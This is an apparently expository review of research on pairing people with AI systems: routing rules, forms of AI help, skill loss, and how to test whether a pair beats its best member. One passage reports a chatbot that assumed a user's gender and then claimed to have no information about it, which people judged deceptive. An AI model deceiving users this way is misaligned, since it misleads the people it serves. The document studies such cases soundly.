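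Learned deferral needs a lot of data on the people who will receive the cases. Many of the experts in Mozannar and Sontag's experiments were simulated, including those who read the chest X-rays, so the experiments provide little evidence of how well the method works with real staff.

The method also treats the person's skill as fixed. The fact-checkers in Jain's study improved by more than 7 points with practice, so a rule based on their early answers would have become out of date. Once a rule is in use, the person answers only the cases it sends them, so there is no data on how they would have done on the rest. Sending a small random sample of all cases to both the person and the AI would provide that data.

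### Extra people, delay and responsibility

For 1,000 cases, advice takes 1,000 human answers and the tie-break rule takes 1,200 to 1,490. Compared with advice, the tie-break rule gets about 45 more cases right for roughly 330 extra answers, or about 7 extra answers per additional right decision. That may be worthwhile for cancer screening but not for sorting reviews. If the AI alone would be as accurate as the tie-break rule, the more than 1,300 human answers add no accuracy.

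Routing can take much less work. In Jain's study, only 146 of every 1,000 sentences went to people, but each received about 5.5 ratings, or around 800 in total. At the study's average of 25 ratings an hour, that is about 32 hours of work for 16 more correct answers, or 2 hours for each. Using one rater per sentence would take far less time but lose some of the gain, because individuals are less accurate than a majority vote.

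Delay depends on when the extra person is available. A tie-breaker can start only after the first person and the AI have disagreed, which is a problem in an emergency department at night. Berger and colleagues suggest using senior staff as tie-breakers, since they would see only the disputed cases. This should improve accuracy, but the disputed cases may have to wait because senior staff are the busiest.

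Responsibility is simplest to assign when the AI only gives advice, because the person who makes the final decision can answer for it. Under the tie-break rule, at least one person always supports the final answer, since the AI's vote alone can't decide it. Berger and colleagues consider this an important advantage where the law or the public expects a person to be accountable. This may also be the best reason to use the rule where it is only as accurate as the AI alone. Steyvers and Kumar ask why a person should be involved when the AI is more accurate, unless there are legal or ethical reasons. The organisation still has to decide who signs off on the decision when the tie-breaker overrules the first person.

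With threshold routing, the AI decides most cases without a person seeing them, including 85% of the sentences in Jain's study. This is acceptable for checking a chatbot's output but not for diagnoses that a physician has to sign. If a physician reviews the AI's confident answers before signing them, those answers become advice again, and the physician may override some that are correct. The accuracy measured for routing then no longer applies.

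## Designing the AI's help around the person

Where a person makes the final decision, the organisation still has to choose what help the AI gives. Help can raise a person's average accuracy even though they catch fewer of the AI's mistakes. Splitting the person's accuracy by whether the AI's own answer is right shows when this happens:

$$q_0 = P(\text{person right} \mid \text{AI wrong}), \qquad q_1 = P(\text{person right} \mid \text{AI right}).$$

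Overall accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by how often the AI is wrong and right:

$$\text{accuracy} = (1 - A_{AI})\,q_0 + A_{AI}\,q_1.$$

The radiologist with 100 X-rays is an example.

| | AI wrong (15 X-rays) | AI right (85 X-rays) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 8 right (53%) | 62 right (73%) | 70% |
| Radiologist with AI | 6 right (40%) | 76 right (89%) | 82% |

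She gained 12 points overall while correcting fewer of the AI's mistakes. This happens more easily with a more accurate AI, because following it gives the right answer on more items. With an 85%-accurate AI, a 1-point rise in $q_1$ offsets a fall of more than 5 points in $q_0$.

If her decision is final, 82% is better than 70%. But if the hospital employs her to catch the AI's mistakes, or a routing rule chooses between her answer and the AI's, the opportunity matters more. The opportunity fell from 8 X-rays to 6, and oracle accuracy fell from 93% to 91%.

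### A large test of two kinds of help

Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items from eight datasets. The tasks included checking facts, spotting deception by an AI assistant, and deciding whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. People worked alone or with one of two kinds of help, both adapted from Xu and colleagues. In one, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short reason but no confidence score. In the other, Gemini split the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

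The table compares the accuracy of three-person committees with and without the AI's help. The figures for items the AI gets right combine the published gains of 7.3 and 11.5 points with baselines inferred from the other results.

| | Sonnet's candidate answers | Gemini's subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Items the AI gets wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Items the AI gets right | 76% → 84% | 78% → 89% |
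| All items | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but the opportunity shrank from about 13% of all items to 7% with Sonnet's help and 8% with Gemini's. People with help made more of the same mistakes as the AI.

The change in accuracy with help also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With either kind of help, accuracy was over 30 points higher on questions about when groups of people should be treated differently. With Sonnet's candidates, it was 26.3 points lower on web fact-finding and 6.2 points lower on spotting deception. On detailed plans that a household robot should refuse as unsafe, accuracy was 89.7% without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. Accuracy on safe plans was higher with help, so people with help approved more of both the safe and unsafe plans.

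These comparisons are observational, because Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and their records do not show whether they assigned people at random. All the unaided answers about household robots came from only 11 people, who may have been unusually cautious. On web fact-finding, the AI that helped people could not search the web, while the AI used for comparison could. The large loss there may therefore reflect poor advice more than a general problem with showing several answers.

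The researchers also caught two errors that would have distorted the results. Unaided committees had about seven answers per web question because older data was included, while committees with help had three, and larger committees vote more accurately. On another dataset, the scoring software had discarded 26% of unaided answers over formatting, but almost none of those given with subtasks. Anyone comparing forms of help should check that each condition has the same number of answers per item and loses the same share of them.

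Routing did not recover the lost corrections. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human condition. Even when they picked the rule that did best on the test items for each combination, the average result was 0.3 points below the score of the people or the AI, whichever was higher. Some rules helped a little, and on all the test items the best rule using unaided answers scored about 1 point above Sonnet's 67.0%. Perfect choices would have added 12 points.

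This is difficult partly because the AI can be wrong every time it answers. On unsafe household tasks, routing missed 39 human corrections because Sonnet had given the same wrong answer in all five attempts. One rule for Gemini always chose the AI, so it missed all 418 corrections that people could have made. Subtasks also made people more confident, which led the routing rule to choose their answers more often. Combined accuracy was 0.5 points lower than with unaided people, though this could easily be due to chance.

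### Which AI to pair with a person

*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) argues that a slightly less accurate AI can be a better partner if people can predict when it will be right. The argument covers the case where the person either accepts the AI's recommendation or solves the problem alone.

Suppose a person working through 100 items is right on 75% of every kind. One AI is right on 80 items and equally confident in all 100 answers, so the person does best by accepting every answer and gets 80 right. A second AI is right on 78 items: 57 of the 60 it is sure about and 21 of the other 40. If the person accepts its answers on the 60 and solves the other 40 themselves, they get 57 + 30 = 87 right.

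The proposal is to train the AI to maximize the pair's expected payoff, given the person's skill and the penalty for mistakes. In experiments on real datasets, this gave a higher expected payoff than training for accuracy. However, expected payoffs depend on an assumption about how people decide when to accept advice. The benefit also shrinks if the person struggles with the same 40 items as the AI, as people often did in the routing studies.

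Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested the idea with people. They first worked out how well an ideal person could do with an AI whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones to a given degree. Let $c$ be the person's accuracy, assumed to be the same on every item, and $d$ the gap between the AI's average confidence when right and when wrong, measured in standard deviations on the log-odds scale. The person follows the AI only when its confidence implies that it is more likely to be right than they are. The pair's accuracy is then

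$$A_J = c\,\big[A_{AI}\,\Phi(r) + (1 - A_{AI})\,\Phi(r + d)\big] + A_{AI}\,\big[1 - \Phi(r)\big],$$

$$\text{where } r = \frac{\text{logit}(c) - \text{logit}(A_{AI})}{d} - \frac{d}{2}$$

and logit means log-odds. The first term covers items where the AI isn't confident enough to follow, and the second covers items where the person follows it and it is right. The gap $d$ corresponds to an AUROC of $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$.

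In the experiment, 110 people watched three-second animations of coloured dots and named the most common of four colours. They then saw an AI's answer and confidence, could revise their own answer, and finally saw the correct one. Each person was randomly paired with one of five simulated AIs. Before seeing the AI's answer, people were right 55% of the time on average, which is the value of $c$ used in the table.

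| AI's accuracy | AI's AUROC | Pair's accuracy from the formula | Pair's accuracy in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

With AI accuracy fixed at 66%, better confidence discrimination was worth up to 11 points to the pair. The 55%-accurate AI was as useful as the best of the 66%-accurate ones, and clearly more useful than the other three. (The formula isn't a strict upper limit, because people's own confidence varied between items and they could use that too.)

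This is good evidence that people can use an AI's confidence when it is informative and they get constant feedback. The practical gain is probably smaller, since few real systems come close to an AUROC of 0.99. In Shi and colleagues' data, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. In the dots experiment, people whose AI gave confidence scores with an AUROC of 0.76 did only 2 points better than those whose AI gave useless scores.

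Organisations may also rarely have to choose between accuracy and confidence discrimination. Li and Steyvers compared 102 versions of older language models on a reading test and found a correlation of 0.84 between the two, so the more accurate models' confidence was usually also better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Confidence discrimination is most useful for choosing between models of similar accuracy, and a team can measure it on its own past cases without recruiting anyone.

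### What to show

A confidence score helps a person only if it differs between right and wrong answers on the cases they handle. Shi and colleagues found that recalibrating the scores on pooled data reduced the overall calibration error to between 4 and 9 points, but the error within each dataset stayed at 14 to 18 points. A score can therefore look well calibrated across mixed tasks and still mislead someone who does only one of them.

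Explanations carry a different risk, because a reason given for an answer is usually an argument for it, whether or not the answer is right. In one of Shi and colleagues' deception items, a chatbot's reply about eating disorders assumed that the user was male. When the user then asked about their gender, the chatbot said it had no information about it. All three people working alone correctly called this deceptive. People given help saw the right answer with a reason for it, but they also saw an argument that the chatbot had truthfully admitted to not knowing, and two of three accepted that argument.

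Offering several candidates rarely prevented this, although it is supposed to remind people that the first answer might be wrong. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another was right, people who chose one of the candidates picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception items and 16% when judging which chatbot reply a user had preferred. They did not know which candidate Sonnet had ranked first, so they were not just deferring to its ranking. The wrong answer probably looked better to them for the same reasons Sonnet had ranked it first.

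Subtasks were meant to give people the parts that the AI couldn't do. But on questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions, so people were mostly checking its work. Subtasks can also mislead people when the AI knows the answer. On a question about a Danish film director, Gemini's final answer was right, but people saw only its intermediate steps. Three people each started from a different pre-filled fact and arrived at a different wrong director.

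The most promising option so far is to show people evidence without a verdict. In Jain and colleagues' study, this at first helped fact-checkers without making them worse where the AI was wrong. Shi and colleagues recommend testing this option on items where the AI is confidently wrong. Systems that route items by the AI's confidence never send these to a person.

### When to show it

Kahn (2025) reported in a December *Fortune* newsletter, *The problem with ‘human in the loop’ AI?*, that doctors working with ChatGPT made better diagnoses than either did alone, but only if ChatGPT gave its opinion first. If the doctor went first, the results were worse than ChatGPT's alone.

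Kahn does not name the study, but the description closely matches *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a preprint by Everett, Bunning and colleagues. The journal version, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), does not support the claim that these pairs beat the AI. Seventy US physicians diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to compare its reasoning with the physician's. Blinded graders scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

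| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The AI alone scored highest (the abstract gives 90%, which seems to be the median). Its lead over the physicians who saw its opinion first was not statistically significant, and neither was the 3.0-point difference between the two orders (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). The trial was only large enough to detect differences of about 10 points or more. Tejeda and colleagues' image experiment also found no clear effect of timing.

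One result suggested that order matters. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that affect a patient most directly, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16) than those who saw it second. Seeing it second still helped, as scores on these parts rose in 52 cases after the physician saw it and fell in 12. Everett and colleagues describe the trial as exploratory, so the advantage of AI-first needs confirming, preferably with real patients.

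In the trial's physician-first version, physicians pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case, and these seem to have influenced the AI even though the researchers had told it to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, but only 3% of the time when it went first. An AI that repeats the physician's ideas has less to add, and its agreement is poor evidence that the physician is right.

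A simple precaution is to have the AI analyse the case before it receives the person's answer, and to hide the result until the person has answered. The two opinions are then independent, and the organisation has the paired answers it needs to measure opportunity and reliance. On the current evidence, this seems the best default when time allows, although decisions may be somewhat less accurate than if the AI's opinion were shown first. It also makes people attempt every case themselves, which may matter for their skill.

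### Skill can grow or fade

So far, we have treated the person's ability as fixed, but the help they get may change it. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. In their study, 124 people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a 20-minute period when some of them could ask an AI for help. Each puzzle involved putting six objects in order, and each request revealed the correct position of one object but slightly lowered the person's score.

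The 75 people who never used the AI nearly doubled their speed, from 2.03 correctly placed objects per minute to 3.86. In the randomised comparison, people improved by 1.95 objects per minute without AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. The trend suggests that cheap help slows learning, but the difference between no AI and cheap help could well be due to chance. Every group improved, so any harm was slower learning rather than a loss of skill.

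In the study, a regression used people's performance in the middle period to predict their final unaided performance. It overestimated the final performance of people who had used the AI by 0.22 objects per minute, and underestimated that of people who hadn't by 0.15. Someone's results with an AI are therefore a biased measure of what they can do without it.

Wu and colleagues also fitted a model in which ability can change:

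$$a_i^{after} = a_i^{before} + \delta_i, \qquad E[\delta_i] = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 a_i^{before} + \alpha_2\,\text{solo}_i.$$

Here $\delta_i$ is person $i$'s change in ability, and $\text{solo}_i$ is the share of the middle period they spent working before asking for help. People who worked alone for longer improved more ($\alpha_2 = 0.125$, interval 0.002 to 0.246), but the number of requests was not associated with improvement. People chose when to ask for help, so more motivated learners may have both waited longer and improved more. Still, the association is a plausible reason to let people attempt a problem before offering help.

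Wu and colleagues summarise two other recent studies with similar findings. Liu and colleagues (2026) found that AI help with maths and reading improved people's immediate results but made them less persistent and less accurate once the help was removed. Shen and Tamkin found that AI help could weaken programmers' understanding of code and their ability to debug it, although some ways of using the AI preserved learning.

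### Evidence from colonoscopy

The best-known evidence on skills that people already have comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to mark possible polyps during colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the results. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without the AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5).

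A before-and-after comparison can't establish that the AI caused the decline in detection, because the patients may have changed or detection may have been falling anyway. Budzyń and colleagues were also cautious, concluding that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" unaided detection, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical education site.

A newer prospective study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

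| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced group while they had it. Their later figure of 36.3% was higher than at the start, but the difference almost disappeared once the analysis allowed for which endoscopist did each colonoscopy. The three who had found polyps least often at the start did only 56 of the group's 476 colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the average. For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI's removal were 0.93 times the original odds (interval 0.76 to 1.12). Budzyń and colleagues estimated 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) for adenomas. The Norwegian data make a loss as large as the Polish estimate unlikely in that setting, but they are compatible with a smaller one.

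The two studies may not contradict each other. The AI in the Norwegian study didn't improve the experienced endoscopists' detection, so they may never have come to depend on it. Their exposure was also limited, mostly to between 100 and 300 colonoscopies each. Other findings are more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but it assessed only six endoscopists. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the findings of a study by Okumura and colleagues reassuring. Loss of skill is a real possibility that hospitals should monitor, but the evidence doesn't yet show that it is the usual result.

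### Withholding advice

People may also stop listening to an AI that gives advice they don't need. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, model this with one variable, engagement, the probability that the person follows the AI's advice. Needless advice multiplies engagement by $1 - \eta$. Engagement rises by a share $\eta$ of its distance from 1 when advice prevents a mistake, or when the person makes a mistake alone or by ignoring advice.

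With $\eta = 0.3$, engagement that starts at 80% falls to 56% after one needless piece of advice and 39% after two. If the second piece had prevented a mistake, engagement would have risen to 69% instead. The AI can't observe engagement directly, so it estimates the level from the person's results and plans several steps ahead. It gives advice when the immediate benefit outweighs the harm of being ignored later.

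In one simulation, people were always right on familiar cases and right 30% of the time on unfamiliar ones. Well-timed advice led to 91% accuracy, constant advice to 85% and no advice to 77%. In a broader set of simulations with the same skill levels, well-timed advice beat constant advice by about 3 points (87% against 84%). This advantage disappeared when accuracy on familiar cases was 80% or lower, because the best policy was then to advise all the time.

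These results all come from simulation, and the simulated AI is never wrong. If it made mistakes, high engagement would sometimes do harm. Steyvers and Mayer also let engagement change while skill stays fixed, so the only reason to withhold advice is to keep people listening. If practice builds skill, withholding advice would also help people learn, especially on unfamiliar cases, where, under their model, the AI should give advice.

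### What fixed-skill models get wrong

Most of the models described so far estimate a person's ability once and then treat it as constant. Suppose the radiologist loses some skill after a year with the AI, and her unaided accuracy falls from 70% to 64%. Of the 6 X-rays that she now gets wrong, the AI gets 3 right and 3 wrong. The opportunity falls from 8 X-rays to 5, and the number that only the AI gets right rises from 23 to 26. If she adopts right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, joint accuracy is

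$$64 + 26 \times 0.61 - 5 \times 0.25 \approx 79\%.$$

A model fitted a year earlier would still predict 82% accuracy for her with the AI. It would also overestimate oracle accuracy, which has fallen from 93% to 90%, and her accuracy without the AI. Her accuracy with the AI would reflect only about half of her lost skill, because it fell by about 3 points while her unaided accuracy fell by 6.

A routing rule based on a trainee's first month will usually underestimate their later skill. It will keep sending cases to the AI after the trainee has learned to handle them, which takes away practice that would have improved their skill further.

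The random sample of cases suggested earlier for routing rules can correct both errors if people do those cases without the AI and the model re-estimates their ability from the recent ones. Suppose a radiologist reads 100 cases a month, 10 of them unaided. After six months, the estimate of her unaided accuracy has a standard error of about 6 points, which is too large to detect a 6-point loss. Pooling the data from 20 radiologists reduces the standard error from sampling to a little over 1 point, so a department could notice a general decline within those six months.

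## Testing whether the pair beats its best member

A routing rule or a form of AI help can do well on the cases its designers worked with but fail on new ones. A sound test compares the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together on the same new items. Nobody should have used these items to choose the AI, fit a model of the person or set a threshold.

### Setting up the comparison

Radiologists may remember an X-ray they have already judged, so a study can split the X-rays into two sets. Half of the radiologists read the first set with the AI and the second without it, and the other half do the reverse. Every X-ray is then read both with and without the AI, but no radiologist sees it twice. The AI's version and settings must stay the same throughout.

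Researchers also need to decide in advance how to identify the better member. If they pick whichever scored higher on the test items, luck will tend to inflate the score the pair has to beat. Suppose a radiologist and an AI both have a true accuracy of 80%, and each judges 400 X-rays. Each score has a standard error of 2 points, so if their errors are independent, the higher score will average about 81.1%. A pair with a true accuracy of 80.5% would then usually seem worse than its better member. Researchers can avoid this by using scores on earlier items to identify the better member. If those scores are too close to show which member is better, researchers can test the pair against both and claim complementarity only if it clearly beats each of them.

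Human-AI pairs can be more accurate on average than both the AI and the average human, yet less accurate than the better member of each pair would be alone. Suppose an AI is 80% accurate, half of the radiologists are 90% accurate and the other half are 70% accurate. Using the better member of each pair would give an average accuracy of 85%. Pairs that average 83% fall short of that, although they beat both the AI and the average radiologist, who each score 80%.

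The results should also show the pair's accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, because the AI's help can raise overall accuracy while people correct fewer of its mistakes.

### How many items

Let $D$ be the share of items on which exactly one of two arrangements is right, and $g$ the gain in accuracy that the test should detect. The number of items needed is about

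$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, D}{g^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real. If the pair and the AI differ in correctness on 15% of items, detecting a 2-point gain takes $7.84 \times 0.15/0.02^2$, or about 2,900 items. With a gain of that size, the pair would typically be right and the AI wrong on about 250 items, and the reverse would be true on about 191.

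| Gain to detect | Items needed if 15% differ | Items needed if 30% differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 11,800 | 23,500 |
| 2 points | 2,900 | 5,900 |
| 5 points | 470 | 940 |

A test with 200 items could reliably detect only a gain of about 8 points, even if just 15% of items differ.

The formula assumes that decisions are independent, but some people benefit more from an AI than others. Suppose 30 radiologists each read 98 of the 2,940 X-rays with the AI, and the gains on any two X-rays read by the same radiologist have a correlation of 0.01. The number of readings needed rises by a factor of $1 + 97 \times 0.01$, or almost 2, so the test would need about 59 radiologists instead of 30.

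Researchers need to plan separately for the items the AI gets wrong, because an 85%-accurate AI makes only about 440 mistakes on 2,940 items. If help changes whether people are right on 30% of those, the test could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more in how often people correct the AI. Researchers can run the AI first, include extra items it gets wrong, and weight the results to match the original mix.

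### Common errors

One error is to try many rules on the test items and report the best. Suppose a team tests 20 routing rules on 500 items, and none of them is truly better than the AI alone. If each rule is right where the AI is wrong, or wrong where the AI is right, on a total of 15% of items, its measured gain has a standard error of 1.7 points. The best of 20 independent rules would appear to gain about 3 points by luck. Real rules resemble each other, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The team should choose a rule on one set of items and test only that rule on another.

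Another error is to compare the pair only with the unaided person. Even tossing a coin to decide whether to use an 85%-accurate AI's answer will raise a 70%-accurate person's accuracy by 7.5 points on average.

Researchers can also generalise from too few items. If the benefit of working with an AI varies between items with a standard deviation of 20 points, a test with 15 items has a standard error of at least 5 points, however many people take part. With 500 items, this part of the error falls below 1 point. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined experiments that ranged from 15 items to 500. It weighted each result by how much it varied between participants, so it did not allow for the difference in the number of items.

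### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues found 106 experiments, published in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported results for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They calculated 370 effect sizes as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, a $g$ of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

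| Comparison | Average effect ($g$) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better member | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the person was better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, on decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, on creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

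So the AI usually helped people, but the pair was usually worse than its better member. The result reversed when the person was the stronger member. One set of experiments shows both outcomes, using the same design and an AI that was 73% accurate in each task. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and the pairs scored 69%. On bird pictures, people scored 81% alone and the pairs scored 90%.

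Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. But part of the reversal could come from people's reluctance to change their minds. In the datasets behind the tie-break rule, people adopted advice that contradicted their own answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. If only the person is right on 15 of 100 items and only the AI on 10, the person gains 3.4 correct answers by taking advice and loses 3, so the pair narrowly beats both members. With the same rates, if only the AI is right on 15 items and only the person on 10, the pair finishes 1.9 points below the AI. These rates can't produce a 9-point gain, though, so people probably did judge the AI's advice well on the birds.

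The averages are a poor guide to how any particular pair will perform, because nearly all the variation between results came from real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results provide little evidence about routing or independent aggregation. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate subtasks in advance, and their average effect was positive (0.22) but not statistically significant.

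The evidence is also old. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of these experiments predate the most capable language models, and many used simple classifiers. They are good evidence about how people used the AI of 2020 to mid-2023.

### Did people have a chance to learn?

People in most of these experiments had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first posted in December 2025) reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that a typical study had one session and no practice, with a median of 30 trials across studies. Only 10 of the 74 papers included a condition in which participants were told the right answer after each case.

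The table shows how pairs performed relative to their better member, with and without this feedback. The intervals are 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian equivalent of the ones above.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Experiments where the AI explained its answers | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

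Feedback made little difference when the AI gave no explanations. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can check them against outcomes. This is plausible because explanations of wrong answers can be persuasive. In three studies with trial-level data, participants learned to follow a better AI only when they had useful signs of its reliability.

Still, the evidence for feedback is weak. The estimate for explanations with feedback rests on 24 effect sizes from at most 10 papers, and its interval includes zero. No study randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so tasks where feedback was easy to give may also have suited people better. The direction of the association stayed the same when the researchers controlled for other features of the experiments one at a time, but only an experiment that varies feedback can show whether feedback causes it.

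### The same pattern with generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. By October 2026, they had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Pairs beat people alone by 0.53 (interval 0.45 to 0.61), but fell 0.35 short of the better member (interval −0.52 to −0.18).

Only 171 of the effect sizes, or 9%, came with a result for the AI alone. The second figure therefore comes from a small and possibly unusual part of the research, and the other 91% can't show whether adding the person improved on the AI alone. Pairs did better relative to their better member when the person and the AI divided the work, but that finding is exploratory.

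AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for this analysis, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. It included only peer-reviewed papers, which probably means that many of them tested models that have since been replaced. But the analysis suggests that the earlier shortfall was not limited to simple classifiers.

### Trials in working conditions

In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge saw an AI risk assessment at randomly selected hearings before deciding whether to release an arrestee without bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show how to measure the assessment's effect on the judge's mistakes, even though we can observe what an arrestee would do if released only when the judge releases them.

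Suppose there are 1,000 hearings in each group. Without the assessment, the judge releases 750 people without bail, of whom 150 miss court and 600 appear. With it, the judge releases 740, of whom 135 miss court and 605 appear, so there are 15 fewer wrong releases. Nobody knows how many people in each group would have appeared if released, but random selection makes the two numbers about equal. Releasing 5 more people who appear therefore means wrongly demanding bail from 5 fewer, so the judge makes 20 fewer mistakes per 1,000 hearings. The method assumes that arrestees don't know whether the judge saw the assessment, since knowing could change their behaviour.

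In the real trial, the judge's decisions matched the recommendations 70% of the time when the judge had not seen them and 76% of the time when the judge had, but the rate of mistakes did not change. The trial had no AI-alone group, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results the recommendations could have had alone. The recommendations were clearly worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. The 2024 meta-analysis would lead us to expect a gain when the person is the better member, as the judge was here, but there was none. The assessment was a simple formula based on age and criminal history, so we can infer little about current AI from this result. In *Man and machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the wider research on courts and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

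The largest recent medical trial took place in 2025 in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a language model in their records system. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the AI (interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the trial did not establish a benefit. But expert reviewers rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes more highly.

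Failures were too rare for the trial to detect a modest benefit. It analysed about 4,700 patients in each group, but reliably detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 10,800 in each, even before allowing for similarities between patients of the same clinician. Under-reliance may also have limited the benefit. Reviewers judged about 92% of the AI's advice in a sample of 1,000 serious alerts safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%. The trial had no AI-alone group, so it can't show whether clinicians and AI together did better than either alone.

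The ALLIANCE trial did measure all three, although it used written cases instead of patients. The researchers randomly assigned 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to diagnose three rheumatology cases with their usual resources or with Prof. Valmed, diagnostic software certified for medical use in the European Union. Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues posted the paper on medRxiv, and MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) and Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) summarise its results.

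| | Physicians with the software | Physicians with usual resources | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before using any help | 22.2% | 23.3% | – |
| Right at the end | 33.3% | 35.0% | 33.3% |
| Time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds | – |

The software more than halved the time per case without improving accuracy over ordinary research. Without the control group, the rise in accuracy from 22% to 33% would have looked like a benefit of AI. The physicians also became overconfident, averaging 57% confidence with the software.

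The saving in time is clearer than the lack of effect on accuracy. With about 120 answers in each group, the difference in accuracy has an interval of roughly −14 to +10 points, and the interval would be wider if it accounted for each physician answering three times. Three cases are also too few to represent rheumatology, and one more that suited the software could have changed the result considerably. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026), which reports an earlier trial involving some of the same researchers, did find a benefit for students.

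### Is complementarity the right yardstick?

The physicians in ALLIANCE failed by the standard definition because they were no more accurate than the software alone. A clinic that needs a physician to sign each diagnosis might still welcome the same accuracy in half the time. A pair can also meet the definition by beating both members by a fraction of a point, yet take twice as long.

Ferrario and colleagues accept this objection. Complementarity is a yes-or-no property that ignores the size of the gain and its cost. It can also hide harm to a subgroup, and a pair that includes a perfect AI can never achieve it, even if the person always follows the AI and so makes no mistakes. They still defend complementarity as evidence of reliability. In their view, a patient has good reason to accept a decision if the process behind it usually gives good results. A pair's record of repeatedly beating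 both its members is therefore one reason to trust the way they work together, alongside evidence about training, monitoring and how well the AI suits the task.

This defence is reasonable, but it supports reporting the gain more than it supports the label. A pair that has beaten its better member by 5 points in four separate tests provides much stronger evidence than one that won once by half a point, yet both count as complementary. Ferrario and colleagues themselves advise regulators not to require complementarity, and suggest a measure that includes cost:

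$$\text{net gain} = \text{gain over the better member} - \lambda \times \text{cost},$$

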